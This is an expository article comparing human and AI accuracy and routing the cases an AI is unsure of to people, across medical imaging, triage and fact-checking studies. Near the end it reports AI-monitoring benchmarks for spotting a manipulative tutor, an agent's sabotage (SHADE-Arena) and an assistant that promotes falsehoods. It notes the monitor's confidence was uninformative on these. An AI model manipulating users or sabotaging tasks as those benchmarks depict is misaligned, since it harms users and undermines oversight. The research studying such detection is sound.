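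The effect on accuracy was small, though. The doctors made four errors in those 44 pairs, while random swapping would have produced 44 errors on average. The difference is 40 errors among 2,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. The doctors admitted 86% of all patients, so they probably admitted both patients in most pairs, which gives no evidence that they knew which one was sicker.

Admission may also partly create the outcome it seems to predict, because a patient who goes home can't have an urgent procedure in the hospital. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually chose the procedures and readmissions counted against the decision to send someone home.

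### How a less accurate expert can still help

Much of the gap between the doctors' accuracy of 55% and the score's best result of 79% reflects a choice about which errors to risk. The rule that reached 79% would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the doctors sent home about 1%. With a cut-off of 0, the score was as cautious as the doctors and slightly less accurate.

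An expert can also be less accurate than the algorithm because their judgment is crude and inconsistent, and still add information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* illustrates this with a simple model in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and chance. The algorithm uses only the recorded factor, but uses it precisely. The expert sees both factors, registers each only as high or low, and is inconsistent from one case to the next. The expert can lose more accuracy by handling the recorded factor crudely than they gain from the unrecorded one. Their answers still contain some information about the unrecorded factor, so adjusting the algorithm's estimate using the expert's answer could be more accurate than either alone.

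The test shows that doctors have such information about some patients, but routing requires knowing which ones. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients into groups that were identical on the nine characteristics. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of patients, too few to show where doctors helped. Grouping patients by their total score gave larger groups, and the doctors' decisions predicted outcomes at most score levels. But that result applies only to this score, and a better algorithm using the same nine characteristics might have distinguished between patients with the same score.

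### Groups that no model in a class can separate

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, proposed a compromise that they call algorithmic indistinguishability. Someone first chooses a class of models, such as all the models that a hospital could realistically use. A group of patients is indistinguishable to that class if, within the group, no model's predictions have more than a slight linear relationship with the outcome:

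**|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every model f in the class**

Here X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome, and α is a small tolerance. The covariance is positive if patients with higher predictions tend to have the disease more often, and near zero if the predictions are of little use for telling patients apart. Patients in a group can differ, as long as none of the models can use the differences.

The method splits patients into such groups and checks, within each one, whether the human's judgment is correlated with the outcome. Where it is, a simple formula turns the human's answer into a probability. When the researchers applied this to the bleeding patients, they used the class of all decision trees at most three splits deep. The method sorted more than 5,000 possible combinations of patient characteristics into seven groups.

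Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove a guarantee about squared error, which is the squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened (1 for disease, 0 for none). Within each group, the formula's error is lower than that of every model in the class by at least

**4 × Cov(Y, human judgment)² − 2α**

Suppose half the patients in a group have the disease and the models cannot separate the sick patients from the healthy ones at all, so α is zero. The best prediction any model can make is 50% for everyone, with a squared error of 0.25. A doctor answers yes for 70% of the sick patients and 30% of the healthy ones. The formula predicts 70% after a yes and 30% after a no, which gives a squared error of 0.21. The covariance is 0.10, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, equal to the formula's reduction in error from 0.25 to 0.21.

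This guarantee covers the average squared error of probabilities within a group, for new patients from the same population. It doesn't mean that the doctor's own yes or no is right more often than the AI's. It also depends on finding groups that really are indistinguishable, and finding them gets harder as the class grows.

The choice of class matters most, because a model outside it may be able to separate the patients. If the doctor helps by reading the same X-ray better than the models in the class, a stronger model may learn to read it equally well, and the niche then disappears. But if the doctor helps by knowing about the patient's persistent cough, no model restricted to the X-ray can fully replace that knowledge, and the advantage remains unless the AI is given the information. The method finds both kinds of niche but doesn't distinguish between them.

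### What happened with chest X-rays

The same paper tests the method on 500 chest X-rays, which three radiologists and eight models from a public competition's leaderboard checked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the ground truth. Overall, the three radiologists did about as well as the models. With only eight models in the class, the researchers could form groups directly from the models' yes/no answers.

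One group consisted of the 148 patients (29.6%) whom all eight models called positive. The models were right about 106 of them and wrong about 42. The radiologists' published error rates imply the following counts:

| | False alarms corrected | True cases dismissed | Accuracy in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 71.6% |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 72.3% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 65.5% |
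| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 72.3% |

Alur and colleagues report that all three radiologists outperformed every model in this group. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which correlates answers with outcomes and is zero for a judge who gives everyone the same answer. Measured by accuracy, sending the group to the first or third radiologist would have gained one correct answer in 500, and sending it to the second would have lost nine. The nearly 30% figure is the share of patients in a group where radiologists had useful information, not the share whom radiologists should diagnose in place of the AI.

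The first radiologist's answers carry real information but don't improve the decisions. Before the radiologist answers, a patient in the group has a 72% chance of atelectasis. A yes raises the chance to 79%, and a no lowers it to 49%, which is still about even. The answers could still help a hospital choose whom to test further, or reduce false alarms if it considers them worse than missed cases.

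These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the models lacked, and a better model could erase this niche. Even the existing models might be enough, because the researchers grouped patients by the models' yes/no answers, and the probabilities behind those answers might have separated some of the 148.

Results were similar for two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). At least two of the radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. The samples were too small to tell for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs.

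In a non-medical experiment in the paper, people did have more information than the algorithms. The people looked at photographs of teams that had tried to solve an escape room and guessed which had succeeded, while the algorithms received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling. The best-performing group of people was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. Yet people's guesses still predicted success within every group of photographs that the algorithm could not split further, even when it could use any decision tree up to five questions deep. An AI that could analyze the photographs might use the same clues as the people.

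### Giving radiologists the history and the AI's prediction

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the value of extra information by comparing radiologists' readings with and without it. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 version. The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray, and the researchers randomly varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. The AI was CheXpert, a research model from 2019 that used only the X-ray, so its ranking against the radiologists is now mainly of historical interest.

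Three versions of the experiment dealt with different problems:

- In one, 159 radiologists read separate sets of patients under each of the four conditions, so nobody saw a patient twice.
- In another, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- In the last, 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

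The ground truth came from five chest specialists, whose average probability for each finding had to exceed 50% for it to count as present.

Clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the ground truth by 4%, or roughly 1 percentage point on an average gap of about 22. Some of this improvement may have arisen because the specialists who set the ground truth had also seen the history. Even so, it is direct evidence that radiologists can use information this AI never had.

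Seeing the AI's predictions didn't help radiologists on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their answers toward its predictions. Their judgments improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgments of those who had been confident that a finding was absent. These results support having people read the cases the AI is unsure about before they see its output.

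Agarwal and colleagues attribute the results to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated it as independent evidence even though both judgments relied on the same X-ray. The first error alone would still have left them better off than without the AI, because they would have moved in the right direction but not far enough. The second can push them past the right answer.

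Suppose the chance of pneumonia is 50% before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow and raises the estimate to 70%, and an AI that has detected only the same shadow also reports 70%. The chance is still 70%, because the AI's estimate adds no new information. A radiologist who treats that estimate as independent evidence would square the odds of 7 to 3, giving 49 to 9, or 84%.

Because of these errors, the researchers favored giving most cases to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. They compared these two options with a third, a radiologist using the AI, and included the cost of the radiologist's time. The best option for each case depended on the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined that prediction with their own assessment, the best policy would have given many more cases to a radiologist using the AI. The conclusion therefore depends on how people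 use AI and could change with better training. Two of these economists later studied a similar division of labor in fact-checking.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI too little weight, in an experiment where the AI gave qualitative advice instead of a precise probability. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who gives the AI full weight and ignores any overlap between its evidence and their own. If that person already has more than half of the AI's evidence, a more capable AI can make their decisions less accurate, because they count more evidence twice. Trusting the AI too little partly protects against this, so persuading people to trust it more could make their decisions worse if they still ignored the overlap. The model also implies that developers could make an AI more helpful,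 without making it more accurate, by training it to provide evidence people lack.

### Which radiologists gained from the AI

A 2026 reanalysis asked who benefited from the AI in the chest X-ray experiment. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used all 227 radiologists and 15 types of finding, and scored a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of 50% as the specialists' average. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. (Agarwal and colleagues give a figure of 73%, but they counted treatment decisions on two broad types of finding.)

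Radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate on their own or if their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. With the other trait held constant, a radiologist one standard deviation more accurate than average gained about 0.7 points less, and one whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better than average gained about 0.5 points more. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, an earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists by Yu and colleagues, found that unaided performance did not consistently predict who would benefit.

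Martin measured each radiologist's ability on patients other than the one being assessed, so that a single bad reading could not make someone look both weak and helped by the AI. The result for confidence is less robust than the one for accuracy because it lost statistical significance in several alternative analyses. Both results are correlations, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better might not produce the same gains. A hospital could use the findings to decide which radiologists should see the AI's predictions, but the findings don't identify any cases that people should judge without the AI.

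### Early liver disease and cirrhosis

In the chest X-ray data, the best description of the radiologists' supposed niche was "patients whom all eight models call positive", which doesn't identify any medical feature those patients share. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, found a niche that is easier to describe. They compared an AI model with radiologists' reports on CT scans of people with liver fibrosis (scarring). The ground truth came from tissue samples, so it didn't depend on other radiologists' opinions.

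Among 192 patients at a hospital in Changchun, China, radiologists were better at detecting cirrhosis, the most advanced stage of fibrosis, and the model was better at detecting earlier stages. At about the same specificity, the radiologists found 66% of the cirrhosis cases and the model found 52%. For fibrosis of at least moderate severity, the radiologists found 67% and the model 72%, a difference of only five patients. This makes medical sense because cirrhosis often visibly changes the liver's shape and surface, while early scarring leaves few signs a person can see.

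But nobody can send only the patients with cirrhosis to radiologists, because the scan is supposed to show who has cirrhosis. Zheng and colleagues instead used the model's own probabilities to decide which patients to send, extending CoDoC, the learning-to-defer system from breast screening, to several stages of disease. Their system sent 36 of the 192 patients to radiologists. This helped in 23 cases, giving a stage that matched the tissue sample or came closer to it.

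The combined system's overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. On an index that works like AUC for ordered stages, it scored 0.92, the radiologists 0.91 and the model 0.90. The clearest difference was on the patients the system left to the model, where the model scored 0.92 and the radiologists 0.87. The researchers did not find the split between cirrhosis and early disease at two other hospitals, with 99 and 50 patients, so a routing rule based on that split in Changchun might have sent the wrong patients to radiologists elsewhere.

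## Fact-checking the claims an AI rater is unsure about

The medical studies offer little evidence that people can improve on an AI clearly more accurate than they are, but fact-checking offers more. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether ordinary crowdworkers could improve the verdicts of an AI rater that far outperformed them overall.

The rater checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out relevant quotations, explain what they showed about each claim, and give a verdict. The crowdworkers, recruited through the site Prolific, had no special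 skill in fact-checking but could also search the web. An average of about five crowdworkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the human answer.

### Routing by agreement among 50 answers

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded answers in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. They took the most common answer as the AI's verdict and the share of answers that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 answers were "accurate", for example, the confidence was 0.61. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 0.5.

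People then decided every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI decided the rest. The paper gives accuracy for all the sentences and for the 280 that went to people, and the figures for the remaining sentences follow by subtraction:

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Human majority | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |

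The routed system scored 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The gain rule gives the same answer. People decided 280 of 1,918 sentences (14.6%) and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those, so the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which is about 30 more correct verdicts.

Routing worked because the human majority's accuracy was only about 11 points lower on the AI's low-confidence sentences than on its high-confidence ones, while the AI's own accuracy was more than 30 points lower. Results from Xu and colleagues showed that this difference doesn't appear on every task.

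The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to exaggerate a gain. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and the advantage reappeared when they collected new human ratings of the same sentences. A more informative test would choose the threshold on one set of sentences and apply it to another.

### When a confidence threshold can be trusted

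*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a similar threshold to decide when to pass a case from an AI judge to a stronger AI. The first judge decides only the cases where it is confident enough. A user picks a target, such as 80% agreement with human judges, and the method statistically guarantees that the judgments it accepts will meet that target. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement, the method judged almost 80% of the comparisons and reached 80% agreement on those, using much cheaper models.

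The guarantee depends on how well confidence separates good judgments from bad ones. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) compared learning a confidence ranking from examples with using GPT-4's confidence unadjusted. The learned ranking met a target of 85% agreement more often.

Neither method tests whether people would do better than the AI on the cases it leaves to them. Both treat human judgments as the ground truth, which makes sense for measuring preferences but counts people as right by definition. Jain and colleagues had separate reference verdicts, so they could check both the people and the AI.

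An AI's stated confidence can be a poor guide to which of its claims people should check. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the die, but 15 when it was detailed enough for nearly perfect predictions. Sending people the predictions with the lowest stated confidence would have worked no better than choosing at random.

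Lail, who works at the evaluation company Composo AI, also separates two reasons why an AI judge may be uncertain about how experts would label something. The experts may disagree among themselves, in which case one more opinion won't settle the matter. Or the judge may have too little information about what the experts think, in which case asking them helps. Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of 3,113 sentence pairs, each already labeled by 100 people, to receive more labels. Choosing the pairs where the judge seemed to lack the most information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty. But a much simpler rule, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far, did about as well.

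Jain and colleagues used agreement among repeated answers instead of stated confidence, and checked that accuracy rose with agreement. Some of their 280 sentences may still have been ambiguous rather than difficult, and on those neither a person nor a better AI could reliably match the reference verdict.

### What to show the person who checks

The crowdworkers in the first experiment saw nothing from the AI. Jain and colleagues next asked whether some of its work could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of people. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

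- One group saw only the AI's searches and their results.
- One also saw the evidence, meaning the quotations the AI had selected, with links to the web pages.
- Six saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, the AI's verdict, and its confidence.
- One saw a debate, in which one AI answer argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

Only the group with search results and evidence did significantly better than the unaided group. Its members were right 73.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% for people working unaided. (These figures are for individual raters, who are less accurate than a majority vote.)

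Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why adding more of its output didn't help:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on the sentences; the paper does not report it. People who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence gained about half as much when the AI was right and lost nothing when it was wrong.

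Over-reliance was statistically significant whenever people saw the verdict together with either the reasoning or the confidence. The AI's confidence was low on all these sentences, which should have warned people, but those who saw it with the verdict still did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone had no significant effect when the AI was wrong, and neither did the debate or the search results alone. But the debate and the search results didn't help when the AI was right either. The debate was about twice as long as any other version, and people may have stopped reading it.

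As in breast screening, routing makes over-reliance on the AI more harmful. The AI was wrong on about one in eight of all 1,918 sentences, but on two in five of the 280 that were routed. Quotations from web pages are safer because they can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them. Every version of the assistance also made raters slower.

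*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm from explanations. In its experiment, 208 crowdworkers each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict and how certain the AI was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, and everyone could open the two documents the AI had relied on. People accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference.

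Access to the documents may have protected people from bad explanations, since almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. But the results are only loosely comparable with those of Jain and colleagues. Everyone in the experiment by Warren and colleagues saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment couldn't measure how much harm the verdict did. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, which makes caution easier than having to say whether a claim is true. Explanations did make people less likely to open all the documents. Of those without an explanation, 83% did so, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one.

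### Practiced raters gained nothing from the evidence

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with assistance. They collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and evidence, and took majority votes. The routed system reached 91.3%, which is 3.6 points better than the AI alone and 2 points better than routing to unaided people. If the threshold was still 0.62, the gain rule implies that the assisted majority was right on about 85% of the low-confidence sentences.

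But the extra 2 points may have come from practice rather than the evidence. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, since they had opened the round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later wave, they tested the effect of the evidence more fairly by collecting new unaided ratings at the same time as the assisted ones.

Unaided raters had improved a lot by then. On the low-confidence sentences, individual accuracy was 74.1%, up from 67.3%, which was slightly better than the earlier group had managed with evidence. Routing to the new raters gave the following results, using majority votes and the same threshold:

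| What people saw | Accuracy of the routed system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence made almost no difference, while the full output reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. One explanation is that the evidence had mostly helped with tasks that practiced raters could do themselves, such as finding the right web page. The better raters may also have been more likely to return, in which case not all of the improvement came from learning. Either way, unaided human judgment provided most of the gain over the AI.

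### Deciding what to automate from one curve

Jain and colleagues had to run a new experiment for every form of assistance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses a single set of measurements to predict how well many arrangements would work, and applies this method to statements that are either true or false. Two of the three economists also worked on the chest X-ray study. The figures here come from the paper's August 2026 revision.

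Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it should answer "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. Let V(x) be the chance that a person answers correctly after seeing *x*. V(x) can be higher than the AI's accuracy because the person may also know something about the subject or look it up, but it can be lower if the person wrongly overrules the AI.

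The AI should decide the cases where its accuracy is higher than the curve V(x), and a person should decide the rest. In the experiment, people shown a prediction of 50% were right 62% of the time, while the AI did no better than chance, so people should decide those statements. When the prediction was 81%, people were right 79% of the time and the AI 81%, so the AI should decide.

V(x) also determines how much of the AI's prediction to show. Suppose there are 100 statements, and the AI gives 42 of them a 24% chance of being true and the other 58 an 81% chance. About 57 of the 100 are true. A designer could hide the individual predictions and tell people only that each statement has a 57% chance. The measured curve gives the accuracy of each option:

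| Arrangement | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People see 57% for every statement | 64 |
| People see 24% or 81% | about 76 |
| The AI decides | about 79 |

Showing the separate predictions is better here because V(x) is convex, meaning that it curves upward like a shallow bowl. A straight line between any two points on such a curve never runs below it, so people do at least as well on average when they see two separate predictions as when they see the average of the two. If a confident prediction made people stop thinking, the curve could bend the other way in places, and hiding some of the AI's confidence would then improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this in their data. With a convex curve, the best achievable accuracy is

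**the average, over all cases, of the largest of V(x), x and 1 − x**

The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or the mix of cases behind the number. People who see "70%" must do equally well whether the AI gave every case 70% or gave half of them 50% and half 90%. The assumption would fail badly if people and the AI found the same cases easy, because people would then do well on the 90% cases even without knowing which they were.

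### Testing the predictions

The experiment had two stages. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited through Prolific each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers used these judgments to estimate V(x). In September, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia, and 65% of them were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Participants had a link to a Google search, earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance at $20, and saw the right answer after every statement.

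| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% |
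| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Routing the statements to which it gave a probability between 33% and 69% to people who saw its prediction raised the score by 1.6 points, so people added value here too. But routing scored only 0.2 points higher when people saw the prediction than when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

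The predictions were good, considering that most of these arrangements had not been part of the first stage. The largest error was for people working without the AI's prediction, who did 1.6 points better than expected. This is probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also slightly easier for people, which slightly breaks the method's assumption. The method did better than a simpler approach that assumes people's accuracy stays the same as it was without AI. For the lowest of the three rough predictions, the simpler approach would have predicted 61% accuracy, while V(x) correctly predicted 73%.

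### Why people did worse than the number in front of them

In the first stage, people did worse than the AI whenever its prediction was below 33% or above 69%, even though they could have matched it by copying its answer, without knowing anything about the statement. They gave its prediction too little weight and stuck with their own view on statements where the AI was more likely to be right.

This is the only reason automation improved accuracy in the experiment. If people combined the AI's prediction with their own knowledge perfectly, V(x) would never fall below the AI's accuracy, so letting the AI decide could save labor but not improve accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which a strong AI does best alone only because people ignore the overlap between its information and theirs.

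People's main error in the fact-checking experiment was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment were not overconfident, but they gave the AI too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate their abilities but be more open to advice. This is a guess, because it rests on only two groups, which did different tasks.

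People also made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave 50%. This did little damage. The clearest loss was on statements the AI rated as probably false, where the researchers estimate that people using their own information would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. A system that automates confident predictions avoids the problem, because people never see the statements the AI is confident about.

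A designer might try to overcome people's stubbornness by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly lower than if they had been shown unexaggerated predictions.

### What a stronger AI leaves for people

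Because V(x) describes people, the researchers could combine it with a newer AI's predictions without running another experiment. They did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements:

| AI | AI alone | People decide everything and see its prediction | Best division of labor | Share of statements left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
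| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

If Sol had web access, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. By the gain rule, people are about 3 points more accurate than Sol on those statements. Most of them are near the edge of the range where people do better, so letting Sol decide them instead would lower accuracy only a little. Letting people decide every statement would lower accuracy by more than 3 points, whereas with GPT-4o it would have raised accuracy slightly.

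Even the small remaining gain is uncertain, because the estimate assumes that people add as much to Sol's predictions as they did to GPT-4o's. People in the experiment could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so some of what people added may have been information that Sol can now find itself. If so, V(x) would be lower with Sol, and people might have no advantage left.

The ground truth is also less reliable at this level of accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the database, they judged the database wrong or ambiguous on 12. If that rate held generally, more than half of Sol's apparent errors would not be clear mistakes. Faulty labels would also make Sol's calibrated predictions look less certain than they should, which could send statements to people unnecessarily.

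### Whether assistance adds anything to routing

In both experiments, routing uncertain claims to people improved on the AI alone, by 1.6 points in each main comparison. The results seem to conflict on whether AI assistance helps those people further. Jain and colleagues reported an additional gain from showing people the AI's evidence, while Agarwal and colleagues found that showing its prediction added almost nothing.

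| | Jain and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Sentences from a chatbot's answers | Statements based on Wikipedia |
| AI | Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained to check facts, with web search | GPT-4o, without web search |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 73.3% |
| People alone (individuals) | 75.1% at first, 82.7% later | 68.9% |
| Share of claims left to people | 14.6% | 45.5% |
| Assistance tested after routing | Search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict, confidence, debate | A probability |

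The two studies tested different kinds of help. A probability contains little information once routing has removed the confident predictions. The statements that reached people had probabilities between 33% and 69%, so someone who followed the AI would have been right at most 69% of the time, and often not much more than half. Quotations can be useful even when the AI that found them is unsure what they show. The DeepMind group most comparable to the other study's participants saw the AI's verdict and confidence without any evidence, and it also did no better than unaided people overall.

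The raters' skill probably matters as well. In the DeepMind study, evidence raised the earlier raters' individual accuracy by 6 points. A gain of that size on 14.6% of the sentences would raise overall accuracy by about 0.9 points. With the later raters, the routed system gained only 0.2 points, the same as from showing a probability in the other experiment. The sentences and the AI were the same in both waves, so neither can explain why the benefit shrank.

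Skill doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Participants in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were barely more accurate than the 65% they would have scored by calling every statement true. If weak raters benefit most from evidence, these people might have gained a lot from it, but they never saw any. The studies also differed in their claims, the AI's access to the web and the share of cases left to people, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. The results therefore show only that a bare probability is useless after routing, at least for this task, and other kinds of assistance may still help.

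## Nine datasets on which the human niche was small and hard to find

Routing uncertain claims to people raised accuracy by 1.6 points in fact-checking. Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions from nine existing datasets that covered factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. Rishub Jain, the first author of the DeepMind fact-checking study, also directed the study by Xu and colleagues.

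The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. Its verdict was its most common answer, and its confidence was the average it stated when giving that answer, rescaled to improve calibration. On the human side, 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the questions, and the majority view of three people counted as the human answer.

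The researchers dropped one dataset of short factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set the routing thresholds and the other 952 to test them. The fact-checking study used the same sentences for both purposes.

| Dataset | Task | Test items | People | AI | Routed system | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Looking up facts | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 92.8% |
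| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 68.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 25.0% |
| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a tutor that manipulates users | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
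| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting an assistant that promotes falsehoods | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| **All** | | **952** | **49.9%** | **68.9%** | **69.3%** | **77.8%** |

People beat the AI on only one of the datasets, Hidden Agenda, and by a single conversation. Across all the datasets, people were right and the AI wrong on 85 items (8.9%), so perfect routing would have reached 77.8%. The best routing rule got only four more answers right than the AI alone, three in FACTS Search and one in GPQA Diamond.

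That rule sent just 9 of the 85 items to people. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced about five correct AI answers with wrong ones.

The complementarity region was small partly because people and the AI often failed on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, people would have correctly answered about 148 of the 296 questions the AI got wrong, instead of 85.

### Why confidence missed the niche

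The AI's average confidence shows where the 85 items were hiding:

| Who was right | Items | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident about questions that people also got wrong. A low confidence threshold therefore mostly sends people questions they can't answer, while a higher one also sends them many that only the AI gets right. Even the best threshold, chosen in hindsight on the test items, would have scored only 69.5%. Accounting for people's confidence didn't raise that limit.

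Xu and colleagues write that the AI's confidence was similarly distributed across right and wrong answers. This is accurate for the deception datasets but too strong as a general description. They measured discrimination by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in breast screening. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.80 on 191 questions from all eight datasets, so confidence helped predict the AI's errors, but it did not help predict where people would do better.

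Part of that 0.80 may come from differences between datasets. An AI that is less confident on exam questions than on simple lookups will get a high AUROC even if its confidence doesn't separate good answers from bad ones within either group.

On the 306 deception items, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.51, and none of the alternatives the researchers tried did much better. At 0.50, confidence carries no information about which answers are right, so sending people the least confident cases is no better than picking at random, and recalibration can't help. The main cause of the low AUROC was SHADE-Arena, where the AI was wrong on about 40% of transcripts but still confident.

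### Where people and the AI made different mistakes

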